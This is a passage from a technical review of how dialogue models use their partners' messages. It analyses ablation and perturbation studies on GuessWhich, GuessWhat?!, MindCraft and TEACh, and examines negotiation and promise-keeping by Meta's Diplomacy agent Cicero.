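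The information was therefore in the caption all along, and the first guesser had failed to learn how to extract it. The number 49.99 itself suggests how. Suppose a network has collapsed and predicts the same feature vector whatever it reads. It then ranks the candidates in the same order in every game. Each of the 9,628 photographs is the target exactly once, so the target's rank takes every value from 1 to 9,628 once and averages 4,814.5. The resulting MPR is

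100 × (1 − 4,814.5 / 9,628) = 49.99.

A guesser that ranked the photographs at random would also score about 50, but its score would typically differ from 50 by about 0.3 points. Two such guessers would be unlikely to both score 49.99, so it is more plausible that both networks ignored their input.

Testoni and colleagues interpret the ablation differently. They say the dialogues act as a "language incubator" that teaches the network what words mean during training, and that the network then relies mostly on the caption during the game. That would explain why pretrained sentence features can replace the dialogues. But a collapsed network might also have recovered with a different learning rate or longer training, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

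When a model fails after losing an input, the remaining inputs may still contain the answer. The failure shows only that this model, trained in this way, didn't succeed without the missing input. A success is much more informative, since a model that reaches 96.90 from captions proves that captions can support that score. The dialogue-only guesser's failure is therefore no evidence that the dialogues are uninformative. The researchers didn't report a dialogue-only version with pretrained features, or a version with pretrained features and both inputs, which would have shown what dialogue adds for a model that can use captions properly.

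### Did any questioner use the answers?

ReCap and AQM+ improved greatly between the caption and the tenth answer, which is the main evidence that dialogue can help in GuessWhich. ReCap gained 6.2 points. Unlike Q-Bot, it rereads the caption at every turn, and it builds separate representations of the caption and the dialogue before combining them.

However, ReCap's score before the first question may be misleadingly low. Its guessing part was trained only on finished games with all ten answers, so it had never seen an empty dialogue. This is the usual problem with message deletion. A later paper, *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality* (2021), describes ReCap's score as already high with only the caption and fairly stable after very few turns. Perhaps the first few answers contain most of the useful information, or perhaps the presence of any dialogue is enough to raise the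 score. Giving ReCap a conversation about a different photograph would help to distinguish these explanations, but Testoni and colleagues didn't report such a message swap.

The case for AQM+ is stronger. Lee, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Answerer in Questioner's Mind for Visual Dialog Question Generation*, built a questioner that keeps a probability for each candidate photograph and an internal model of how the answerer would reply. After asking question q and hearing answer a, it updates the probability of photograph c by Bayes' rule:

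p(c | h, q, a) ∝ p(c | h) · p̃(a | c, q, h),

where h is the caption and the dialogue so far, and p̃ is the internal model's probability that the answerer would give this reply if c were the photograph. AQM+ picks the question with the greatest expected information gain,

I(q) = Σ꜀ Σₐ p(c | h) p̃(a | c, q, h) ln [ p̃(a | c, q, h) / p̃(a | q, h) ],

where p̃(a | q, h) is the reply's average probability over the candidates. If half of the equally likely candidates contain people and the answerer is reliable, asking about people gains ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A question that would get the same answer for every candidate gains nothing. To keep the calculation manageable, AQM+ considers only 20 likely photographs and 20 questions at a time.

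An agent that works this way can't easily ignore its partner, because the answers enter the update directly. The better it predicts those answers, the more it gains from them. The final score was 94.64 when the internal model was trained on human conversations (AQM+/indA) and 97.45 when it was trained on A-Bot's own answers (AQM+/depA). With an exact copy of A-Bot as the internal model, the score was 99.87, which corresponds to a mean rank of about 13. The dialogues contain enough information to pick out the photograph almost exactly, at least for a listener with an exact model of A-Bot. Some of that information may lie in A-Bot's peculiar mistakes, which a human answerer wouldn't make.

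Lee and colleagues also separated asking from guessing. They took the questions of the imitation-trained Q-Bot but let AQM+ interpret the answers, and the score rose from 95.72 to 96.37. When they did the reverse and gave AQM+'s questions to Q-Bot's guesser, its score didn't improve. The bottleneck was on the listening side. AQM+ also worked well when the researchers blanked the caption or substituted an unrelated one, while the Q-Bots failed completely. (The Q-Bots had never trained without a proper caption, so their failure is less surprising than it sounds.)

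The size of AQM+'s gain needs two qualifications. First, AQM+ has an easier task than Q-Bot and ReCap because it can compare each answer with the one it predicts for particular candidate photographs, whereas they have no access to the candidates during the dialogue. Second, the gain depends on how well the starting model uses the caption. With different loss weights and a different learning-rate schedule, the score from the caption alone rose nearly seven points, from 88.5 to 95.45. AQM+/depA then finished at 98.25, so the dialogue added 2.8 points instead of almost 9. That still removed about 60% of the remaining error, compared with less than 6% for the Q-Bots, so by this measure AQM+ clearly used the dialogue.

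### Games without a caption

In *Dialog without Dialog Data*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2020) removed the caption because it leaves little room for dialogue to add information. They also replaced the thousands of unseen candidates with a pool of two, four or nine pictures that the questioner can see throughout. The answerer's target is a random member of the pool, so without any answers the questioner can guess correctly no more than 50%, 25% or 11% of the time.

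With this design, a score above chance is on its own evidence of communication. For pairs of similar photographs, the researchers' questioner was right 82% of the time after one question and 87% after five. For nine photographs chosen at random, it was right 53% of the time after nine questions. Accuracy is also easier to interpret than MPR, where a few very bad games can lower the average by thousands of places.

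Dialogue can be useful even without a visible pool of candidates. In GuessWhat?!, a related game, the questioner sees the whole picture and must work out which object in it the answerer has in mind. *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality* reports that accuracy in this game keeps rising with each turn, unlike ReCap's accuracy in GuessWhich, which stays flat. The rise suggests that the model uses the answers, though only a test that shuffles their order would show whether it uses their sequence.

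Later researchers also paid more attention to how scores change during the game. *Enhancing Visual Dialog Questioner with Entity-based Strategy Learning and Augmented Guesser* (2021) reports that, of the questioners it compared, only its own kept improving throughout the dialogue. In *Asking More Informative Questions for Grounded Retrieval* (2023), the questioner stops when its confidence in one picture passes a threshold, with a limit of 20 turns. The number of questions then becomes a result too, because a model that was confident enough from the start would stop immediately instead of asking repetitive questions.

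### When people played

A-Bot's answers might still have been informative, even if Q-Bot barely used them. Das and colleagues gave people the dialogues and a pool of 16 pictures, and asked them to guess which picture the bots had been discussing. The right picture's average rank in their guesses was 3.70 for dialogues from imitation-trained bots and 2.73 for dialogues produced after reinforcement learning, so people learned more about the picture from the second set. This is evidence of positive signalling, but it doesn't show whether Q-Bot made much use of the answers.

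In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), crowd workers read the caption, questioned A-Bot for nine rounds and then clicked on pictures in a small pool until they found the right one. Over 560 games, they needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the imitation-trained A-Bot and 7.19 with the reinforcement-learning version. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.44), so the advantage reinforcement learning gave the bots when they played with each other didn't carry over to human partners.

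| Questioner | Mean guesses, imitation-trained A-Bot | Mean guesses, reinforcement-learning A-Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Q-Bot-SL | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Q-Bot-RL | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Replacing A-Bot also made little difference to how well the Q-Bots guessed. Performance depended on which Q-Bot was guessing, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had mainly improved Q-Bot's use of the caption.

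Surprisingly, both Q-Bots did better than people. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention that A-Bot was often inaccurate and that a single wrong answer sometimes misled a player. A Q-Bot whose guesses depend little on the answers would avoid this problem, which may have given it an advantage. The study can't confirm that explanation because it didn't test people's final rankings without A-Bot's answers. Human teams beat random guessing by about 25%, but the caption alone might have been enough for that.

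Cogswell and colleagues tried the opposite arrangement, with people answering and a bot asking. Fine-tuning could have turned the bot's questions into a code that only other bots understood. A questioner they fine-tuned in the usual way picked the target from nine photographs 78% of the time when a bot answered, although many of its questions had become gibberish. When people answered, its accuracy was only 45%. The researchers' own questioner, whose language module they had frozen to keep its English intact, reached 69% with people.

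## Models trained on recorded human dialogues

Many dialogue models learn from recorded human dialogues and never play with a partner during training. Researchers score them on how well they predict what a speaker said, believed or did next. If the people in a dialogue needed each other's help, their messages are probably informative. But the model may not use those messages, because it may be able to predict well without them.

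### Damaging the conversation at test time

One way to test whether a model uses the conversation history is to damage that history before the model reads it. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) tested three small networks this way in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* Two were LSTMs, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary, and one of them also had an attention mechanism for looking back at earlier words. The third was a transformer, which relates all the words to each other directly.

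The networks learned to predict replies in four collections of dialogues. DailyDialog contains everyday conversations, Persona Chat contains small talk between crowd workers with assigned personalities, and bAbI contains machine-generated restaurant bookings. MutualFriends contains dialogues from the game in which two people search their private lists for a shared friend.

The score is perplexity, which measures how surprised a model is by the true reply:

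PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁, x) ).

Here x is the conversation so far and y₁ to yₙ are the words of the reply. A perplexity of 29 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely words.

At test time, the researchers changed the conversation in ten ways. Five changes altered whole turns, by keeping only the last turn, shuffling the turns, reversing their order, dropping the first turn or dropping the last. The other five altered the words within every turn, by shuffling them, reversing their order, or deleting 30% of the words, all the nouns or all the verbs. The table gives the rise in perplexity for four of the changes.

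| Data and model | Undamaged perplexity | Only last turn kept | Last turn dropped | Turns shuffled | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, LSTM with attention | 29.65 | +4.76 | +4.84 | +2.54 | +2.82 |
| DailyDialog, transformer | 28.73 | +3.28 | +2.43 | +0.82 | +0.15 |
| Persona Chat, LSTM with attention | 42.90 | +4.44 | +5.58 | +6.70 | +2.03 |
| Persona Chat, transformer | 40.78 | +1.90 | +1.59 | +1.22 | +0.01 |
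| MutualFriends, LSTM with attention | 10.60 | +32.13 | +1.35 | +1.24 | +2.35 |
| MutualFriends, transformer | 10.63 | +20.11 | +0.81 | +1.06 | +0.07 |
| bAbI, LSTM with attention | 1.06 | +9.14 | +6.75 | +41.21 | +0.25 |
| bAbI, transformer | 1.07 | +4.06 | +0.21 | +0.38 | 0.00 |

Shuffling the words barely affected the transformers, which suggests that they treated each turn as a bag of words. Sankar and colleagues conclude more generally that the models leave much of the available information unused.

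That conclusion fits the small talk better than it fits MutualFriends, the only one of the four collections in which two people had to pool private information to reach a goal. When the networks with attention saw only the last turn of a MutualFriends game, their perplexity roughly tripled or quadrupled. The plain LSTM lost only 1.44 points from the same cut, but its perplexity on undamaged games was already 14.17. It apparently made little use of the earlier turns, and its predictions were worse. (Part of the rise for the other two may have a duller cause. A history of one turn normally means that the game has just begun, so the models may have expected an opening move.)

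### Why a small change in perplexity is ambiguous

Perplexity averages over every word of the reply, and most words depend little on what the partner said. The model is also given the earlier words of the true reply when predicting each word, and these may reveal the topic. Suppose one word in twenty depends on the partner's message, and scrambling the message cuts the probability of that word from 0.9 to 0.1. The average loss per word then rises by (ln 9)/20, or 0.11 nats, which would raise a perplexity of 28.7 to about 32. A rise of about three points, like the transformer's on DailyDialog when it was given only the last turn, could therefore mean the model had lost nearly all the information it needed from the partner's messages.

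Differences in perplexity are also hard to compare across datasets, because the same rise is a larger change in loss when the starting perplexity is lower. Shuffling the turns raised the transformer's perplexity by 0.82 on DailyDialog and by 0.38 on bAbI, where it started at 1.07. Measured as loss per word, the rise was 0.03 nats on DailyDialog and 0.30 nats on bAbI, about ten times larger.

Even a true zero has several explanations. The model may ignore the information that the damage destroyed, or the reply may not depend on it. The damage may also have left the information intact. For example, a shop assistant can still work out what a customer wants from "Coat silk a want I".

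A large change in perplexity doesn't prove that a model uses the dialogue history well, either. The LSTM's perplexity on bAbI rose from about 1 to 42 when the turns were out of order, far more than when the last turn was missing. bAbI's machine-generated bookings follow a rigid script, and a network trained only on that script may make confident but wrong predictions when a dialogue departs from it.

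In *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020) avoided the problem of unfamiliar input by training models on conversations with shuffled turns. They compared these models with ones trained on conversations in their original order, using both perplexity and probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact, such as the topic of a conversation, from the internal states of a frozen model.

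Shuffling the turns made little difference to perplexity or probing scores, even for larger models that had first trained on Wikipedia. The perplexity result suggests that a model can predict these replies about as well as these models did without using the order of turns. The probes are weaker evidence, because several of the eight tasks consist of a single question or request, which has no turns to reorder. An average of ready-made word vectors scored 74.5% across the tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best dialogue model.

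Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, turned the sensitivity test into a training target. If X is the real history, X′ a damaged version and Y a reply, their reward is

R = ln P(Y | X) − ln P(Y | X′),

so the model gains when damage to the history makes the reply less likely. After this training, the average rise in perplexity under damage went from 2.71 to 3.69 on DailyDialog and from 1.94 to 2.37 on a collection of film subtitles. However, a model could earn some of this reward by noticing that a text is garbled and then lowering the probability of every sensible reply. One of their methods of damage replaces some turns with turns from other dialogues, which is close to a message swap. A separate score for that method would have been better evidence that the models had learned to use what was said.

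### When the order should not matter

In GuessWhat?!, the game of finding an object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions, a good player should be insensitive to the order of turns. Each answer rules out some candidates. If Cᵢ is the set of objects consistent with answer i, the objects still possible after n answers are

C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ,

and this set is the same in any order. The exceptions are questions that refer back to earlier ones, such as "Is it in the back?" after the players have established that the object is a car.

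Greco, Testoni and Bernardi (2021), in *Grounding Dialogue History*, gave several models the complete questions and answers from games that people had won, and had them pick the object. They then presented the same turns in reverse order. Every model received a list of the candidates with their categories and positions, and some also received the picture.

| Model | Original order | Reversed order |
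|---|---|---|
| LSTM, text only | 64.7% | 56.0% |
| LSTM, text and picture | 64.5% | 51.3% |
| RoBERTa, no pretraining | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| RoBERTa, pretrained | 67.9% | 66.5% |
| LXMERT, no pretraining | 64.4% | 57.8% |
| LXMERT, pretrained | 69.2% | 65.1% |

The pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a transformer for text, and LXMERT, a transformer for text and pictures, lost the least. RoBERTa's small drop more plausibly suggests that it uses the dialogue well, although it would look like the worst model in the table by the standard of Sankar and colleagues, who treat higher sensitivity as better. People tend to save their most detailed question for the end, and the answer to it is usually yes, so an LSTM can learn to rely on whatever comes last. This fails when the last turn is the vague question that opened the game. The LSTM's large drop is therefore evidence that it relies on the position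 of the turns instead of reading the answers.

A model that ignored the dialogue would also be insensitive to order, so Greco and colleagues needed to test the use of content as well. In games with eight questions, RoBERTa picked the right object 51.0% of the time from the full dialogue, 42.0% without the last turn and 30.1% from the last turn alone. The earlier turns therefore added about 21 points. In three-question games, LXMERT reached 68.6% from the last turn alone and 80.5% from all three, so a model that used only the last turn would still do well in short games. Removing turns creates unusual inputs, but it's hard to see how RoBERTa could have gained so much from the earlier turns without using their content.

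The picture was almost unnecessary. RoBERTa, which did not receive it, scored within 1.3 points of LXMERT. The list of candidates already described the picture in words and coordinates.

### What newer language models do with a long history

Experiments on recent language models don't repeat the ten perturbations, but they strongly suggest that the conversation affects these models' answers. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models answered questions in dialogues of up to 100 turns, and the history had a large and mostly harmful effect on their answers. Their accuracy was about 0.6 over turns 1 to 5 but only about 0.1 from turn 21 onwards. In dialogues where the questions never got harder, their accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 0.10 and 0.14 with the full history, and between 0.82 and 0.86 when they received a verified summary of the current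 state instead.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of the model's earlier replies at a time, then replays the user's recorded messages. The history still had an effect after length was controlled for, and the size of that effect varied with the turn, the task and the model. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) found that a model that has behaved in a certain way, for example by making something up, tends to continue. This held in three families of models across six datasets. Both results concern a model's reliance on its own past words at least as much as on its partner's. A model can depend heavily on the transcript and still neglect its partner's messages.

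A reference game gives better evidence of listening. When people repeatedly describe the same few pictures to each other, their descriptions get shorter, and a newcomer would not understand the later ones. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024) tested multimodal models on such human messages, with and without the record of previous rounds. The models tended to find the shortened messages harder to match to the right picture, and the record helped. Earlier messages show what the short ones mean, but the record also included the earlier choices and feedback on them, so the benefit didn't come from the partner's words alone.

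### MindCraft: two halves of a crafting plan

In small talk and guessing games, it is unclear how much a model should need from its partner. Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) built *MindCraft*, a task inside the video game Minecraft that was meant to make that need clear. Two players have to create a particular block by mining and combining others, and each has part of the recipe. One player might know how to make yellow wool but not what it is for, while the other knows that yellow wool leads to the goal but can't make it. Each player's tools also work on only some of the blocks. The players can communicate only through the game's text chat.

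People talked more when they needed to. In a pilot of 32 games, pairs exchanged an average of 10 messages when both players had the full recipe and the same tools, 15 when only their knowledge differed, 22 when only their tools differed, and 28 when both differed.

Every 75 seconds, the game paused and both players answered questions about their beliefs: whether someone had already made a certain block, whether the partner knew how to make one, and what the partner was making at that moment. The researchers trained networks to predict one player's answers from the other player's point of view. For the question about finished blocks, the best model used video and no dialogue. This is a reasonable approach because a player can often see what the partner has made, but it means that a good score on this question is little evidence that a model uses the dialogue.

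In *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue*, Bara, Ma and colleagues (2023) later added 60 games to the original 100 and had seven people label each message with a dialogue move. The label records what the speaker was doing, such as asking for a recipe or reporting a finished step, and often which block or tool the message was about. The next table gives the models' scores for predicting the partner's answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). Here it is averaged over the possible answers and given out of 100.

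| Input, besides the player's own partial recipe | Finished blocks | Partner's knowledge | Partner's current task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, no dialogue | 53.7 | 49.4 | 6.6 |
| Text of the messages | 45.8 | 45.3 | 3.0 |
| Video and text | 32.7 | 48.3 | 6.2 |
| Dialogue moves | 56.0 | 54.7 | 14.9 |
| Video and dialogue moves | 59.3 | 56.4 | 13.8 |
| Human players | 67.0 | 58.0 | 46.0 |

The top row is a no-message baseline. Adding the text of the messages to the video lowered all three scores, but the hand-made labels, which came from the same chat, raised them by 5.6, 7.0 and 7.2 points. The messages therefore contained useful information that the network couldn't extract from the text, which isn't surprising with only 100 to 160 games to learn from. The caption guesser in GuessWhich similarly failed until it had better sentence features.

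The size of the benefit is uncertain. In *Limits of Theory of Mind Modelling in Dialogue-Based Collaborative Plan Acquisition*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) reran the published code and got lower scores. With video and dialogue moves, they measured 47.3 for finished blocks, below the 53.7 the original researchers reported for video alone. They contacted the original researchers but could not find out why the scores were lower.

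Their own model, which represents the recipe as a graph, did better, and its scores hardly changed with different inputs. On the question about finished blocks, it scored 59.9 from dialogue moves alone, 59.1 with the text of the messages added, 59.6 with video added and 58.9 with all inputs. Differences were similarly small on the other two questions, although video raised the score for the partner's current task from 11.7 to 13.4.

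Every version of the model received the dialogue moves, and a move such as "states a step of the recipe", together with the blocks involved, summarizes a message. The comparison therefore shows that the wording of the messages added nothing to a human summary of them, not that the model needed no dialogue. Only the earlier study's video-only row leaves out the partner's messages entirely.

### Predicting the missing steps of the plan

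The 2023 study also introduced a task closer to the purpose of the game. Let V be the set of materials and E the links from ingredients to products in the full recipe. Player i knows the links Eᵢ and the partner knows Eⱼ. At the end of the game, the model has to predict

- the player's own missing steps, E \ Eᵢ, choosing from all pairs of materials that the player's recipe doesn't already link;
- the partner's missing steps, E \ Eⱼ, choosing only from the links in Eᵢ.

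Bara and colleagues report F1 scores between 71 and 75 for identifying the partner's missing steps, against 17 to 21 for a player's own missing steps. Finding one's own missing steps is much harder by construction. With ten materials there are 100 ordered pairs, and only a few belong to the recipe. For the partner's missing steps, the model only marks each link it already has as known or unknown to the partner. If the partner lacks half of these links, a model that marks every link as unknown has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67, only 4 to 8 points below the reported scores.

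Their models also improved when given features from the networks that predicted the partner's beliefs. The best combinations raised the score from 17.0 to 21.0 for one's own missing steps and from 71.3 to 75.0 for the partner's. These gains looked like evidence that an agent plans better with its partner if it models what the partner thinks.

Bortoletto and colleagues found a much larger improvement that had nothing to do with the partner's mind. In their rerun, the earlier model scored 27.7 on a player's own missing steps. Their graph model, choosing from an unrestricted pool, scored 23.7. They then removed links that the rules of the game make impossible. A product that already has two ingredients can't take a third, for example, and nobody needs to make the materials that are there from the start. With these restrictions, the score was 57.6. (On the partner's missing steps the graph model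 did worse than the earlier one, 56.2 against 65.4.)

Features about the partner's beliefs then made little difference. Across seven combinations of features, the graph model's score for own missing steps stayed between 57.1 and 58.5, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The same was true of the earlier model in the rerun. But the researchers used only three training runs per model. If the significance tests compared those runs, they had little power, because a paired test on three differences needs a t-value above 4.3 to reach significance. The small size of the differences is better evidence than these tests that the features mattered little.

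The models also received the players' true answers instead of predicted ones. The graph model's score on the player's own missing steps was 58.2 without the answers and at most 58.6 with them. Only the earlier model's score on the partner's missing steps rose visibly, from 60.9 to 66.0. But it was exactly 66.0 with each of the seven combinations of answers, which suggests that the content of the answers made no difference.

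Labels giving a partner's true beliefs were of little use for two reasons. For a player's own missing steps, learning that the partner knows how to make blue wool doesn't reveal the recipe, though a message containing the recipe would. For the partner's missing steps, the labels should be more relevant, but players answered only a handful of questions per game, so the questions didn't cover most of the recipe.

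Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that features supposed to capture beliefs probably reflect other patterns in the data. As evidence, they report a probe in which a simple classifier predicted the players' answers about knowledge roughly as well from the internal states of a network trained only to find missing steps (49.8 and 50.8) as from the belief features (50.9). For finished blocks, the belief features did clearly better (60.6 against 51.6 and 49.5). The researchers acknowledge that the similar scores on knowledge could also mean that a network learns something about beliefs by learning to fill in the plan. That seems less likely given how little the true answers helped.

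None of this shows whether the plan models used the messages. Bortoletto and colleagues always included the dialogue moves, and Bara and colleagues reported a run without dialogue only for the belief questions. A no-message baseline matters because the models make their predictions after the game has ended. By then, a player may have watched the partner stack the blocks missing from the recipe. A model that reads the recording afterwards may not need the conversation to reconstruct what the players did, even though the players had to talk to finish the game.

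### Household agents and the wrong fork

Recordings create a further problem when a model has to act. In TEACh's recorded sessions, one person, the commander, tells another, the driver, how to do chores in a simulated house. The driver can ask questions, such as where to find a mug. *Don't Copy the Teacher* (Min, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) examines three agents that take the driver's place and follow the recorded dialogue. ET imitates the human driver's actions directly. FILM and Symbiote have separate parts for understanding language, mapping the room and planning.

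In the main test, the agent reads part of a session and must reproduce the changes the human driver made next. This rewards copying the driver, even the driver's mistakes. If the driver made coffee and left the machine on, an agent that switches it off fails. The researchers found that 36% to 39% of these tests required unnecessary changes like this. ET also copied people's needless handling of objects. It put an object down and picked it up again, or the reverse, in 45% to 47% of tasks, while people had done so in 25% to 28%.

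When the agents instead had to complete a whole chore from the full dialogue, by any method, ET's success rate in unfamiliar rooms was 0.5%, compared with 7.8% on the copying test. FILM's was 2.9%, compared with 10.2%.

Min and colleagues then looked for successes that depended on the commander's answers. They selected tasks in which the human driver had taken a relevant object out of a closed place, such as a cabinet, because a driver would normally have to ask where it was. These tasks made up about a quarter of the test data. They counted a success as using the answer only if the agent also took the object from that place. If an agent was told that the fork was in a cabinet but took another fork from the table, it would pass the ordinary test and fail this one.

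| Agent | Success, familiar rooms | Using the answer | Success, unfamiliar rooms | Using the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET | 8.97% | 0% | 2.39% | 0% |
| FILM | 9.59% | 0% | 1.29% | 0% |
| Symbiote | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is more direct than a change in perplexity because it traces each success to the object that produced it. The ordinary success rates counted tasks as successes even when these agents had not acted on the one piece of information the dialogue was meant to supply.

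Min and colleagues go a little too far in inferring that the agents were simply ignoring the instructions, since FILM, at least, has to read the dialogue to work out which chore to do. The agents also failed at nearly everything, so they may have understood where the fork was but been unable to reach or open the cabinet. Taking the fork from the table is also a valid way to get a fork. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could remove the other forks and compare how often the agent tries the named cabinet when it is given the correct answer and when it is given one from another session.

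## Cicero and the part that talk played in its Diplomacy wins

Unlike the household agents, which could assume that the commander was telling the truth, players of the board game Diplomacy can't assume that about anyone. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who gets 18 wins outright. The game has no dice. Before each move, the players negotiate privately in pairs, but they don't have to keep their promises. They then all submit orders, which take effect simultaneously.

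The players still need each other. A unit can support another unit's move, including that of another player's unit, and an attack usually fails unless it has more support than the defence. But only one player can win outright, so every ally has a reason to turn on the others eventually. Diplomacy is therefore only partly a collaborative task.

In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 games against people in an online league. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report that it averaged 25.8% of the points in a game and its opponents 12.4%. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero clearly played well, but its score doesn't measure how good its negotiation was.

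### A planner joined to a language model

Cicero joins a planner, which chooses moves, to a language model, which writes messages:

1. A network trained on human games reads the board and Cicero's conversations, and predicts each player's orders.
2. The planner corrects these predictions on the assumption that the players also want to do well.
3. The planner picks the orders for Cicero that do best against the corrected predictions.
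4. The language model receives two sets of planned orders, one for Cicero and one that Cicero would like the recipient to follow. It writes a message that fits them.
5. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would help an opponent.

Cicero updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so a partner's reply can change its orders.

In step 2, the planner assumes that player i chooses a policy πᵢ to maximise

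uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the player's expected score, π₋ᵢ is what the others do, and τᵢ is the prediction from step 1. The planner then gives each action a probability proportional to τᵢ(a) exp(Qᵢ(a)/λ), where Qᵢ(a) is the action's expected score.

Suppose England has promised to retreat, and the network therefore predicts a retreat with 90% probability and an attack with 10%. Suppose attacking would also raise England's expected score by 0.1, where 1 is the maximum. The planner then puts the chance of an attack at 13% with λ = 0.3 and at 76% with λ = 0.03. Cicero uses a range of values from 0.001 to 0.3 because it has no way to determine how closely a given player will follow the moves predicted from the conversation. As a result, it partly discounts what players say, which is reasonable in a game where the sender may profit from a lie.

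The expected scores come from a network that was trained by self-play and takes no messages as input. Improving that network can raise Cicero's results without any change to the language model, so a high game score may reflect only planning skill.

### The original case that dialogue mattered

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the effect of messages with a position in which Cicero, playing France, has offered England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England refuses, Cicero attacks. If England accepts but asks Cicero to abandon two territories, Cicero withdraws the fleet and keeps its armies where they are. The board is the same each time, so Cicero's changes in behavior are positive listening, although the researchers chose this position as an illustration.

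*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), a companion document by the same team, reports how often in league games a player supported another's move and that move took place. Cicero's final orders produced 2.60 such cases per game, compared with 2.08 for the orders it had planned before the turn's negotiations. The figure was 1.58 for a strong program that ignores all messages and 3.51 for people. No new information about the board arrives during negotiation, so the rise from 2.08 to 2.60 suggests that either Cicero or its partners adjusted to the messages they received.

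The team also ran simulated games in which one version of Cicero faced six identical opponents, either full copies of Cicero or imitation agents, which copy human play without planning. An imitation agent won only 4.5% of the points against six Ciceros.

| Version of Cicero | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | not reported |
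| Sends none and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Values learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |

Cicero scored much worse against the imitation agents when it sent no messages, but Brown and colleagues warn against reading much into this. Its score against these opponents depended almost entirely on how many messages it sent, and was slightly higher without the nonsense filters. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, so the imitation agents had learned to treat a talkative player as an ally.

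The wording of a message could also mislead imitation models. In one position, the imitation model gave a 94% probability that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not done, and the model gave Belgium a probability of 85%. People usually send such thanks only after a real agreement, and the model treated this consequence of agreement as a cause of it.

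The games against six Ciceros are better evidence because those opponents check a message against the sender's interests. Blocking messages in both directions still lowered the score by 3.8 points, more than a quarter of what the full version scored. Weakening the planner's values lowered it by 6.1 points, so talk helped in these games, but less than planning did.

### Comparing promises with orders

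Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined Cicero's negotiation itself in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games, each with two to four human players. People filled 69 places in total, and Cicero filled the other 99. The human players knew that programs were taking part.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it filled 59% of the places and would have won about 14 if everyone had played equally well. Its advantage is clearer in the average number of supply centres at the end, where it beat the human average with all seven powers, by 0.2 centres as Italy and by 6.9 as Austria.

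To compare what players said with what they did, the researchers recorded each player's plans before negotiation and final orders afterwards. People entered their initial plans by hand, while Cicero's came from its internal records. The messages were harder to compare, so annotators translated 8,878 pieces of dialogue from human games into abstract meaning representation, a notation for who does what to whom. The researchers then trained a parser on these translations. If England offers to support Germany into Sweden and Germany agrees, the parser should extract a German fleet's move to Sweden.

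Write m for a move mentioned in a message, Pⱼ for player j's initial plan and Fⱼ for j's final orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues then define two events:

- Player j breaks a commitment if j says it will make move m, but m ∉ Fⱼ.
- Another player persuades j if that player suggests m, and m ∉ Pⱼ but m ∈ Fⱼ.

In the example, Germany breaks its commitment if it attacks England in Norway instead. England persuades Germany if Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but goes to Sweden.

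| Sender and receiver | Broken commitments per 100 messages | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5 | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2 | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8 | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6 | 7.0% |

People and Cicero each tried to persuade in roughly 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with each other about twice as often as Cicero did with them. Cicero also broke fewer commitments. This probably has more to do with how it writes messages than with any preference for keeping its word, since the language model describes whatever Cicero currently plans to do. When choosing its own orders, Cicero uses a λ of only 0.003, so a move that the conversation makes ten times less likely is still worth playing if it adds more than 0.7 percentage points to the expected score.

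The figures for broken commitments are unreliable. In a sample of about 4,800 messages, experts confirmed only 51% of the cases the detector flagged, and the detector missed 29% of the cases the experts found. It also can't detect false promises of alliance, because they don't specify a move. The persuasion detector was right 81% of the time, but it counts a success whenever someone adopts a suggestion, even if they would have changed plans anyway.

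Another reason to be careful with Cicero's low persuasion rate is that Cicero only suggests moves it already considers fairly likely for the recipient. If the recipient had already planned the move, the suggestion can't count as persuasion. A message that convinces a wavering neighbour to stick to a peaceful plan doesn't count either, although it may save Cicero from an attack.

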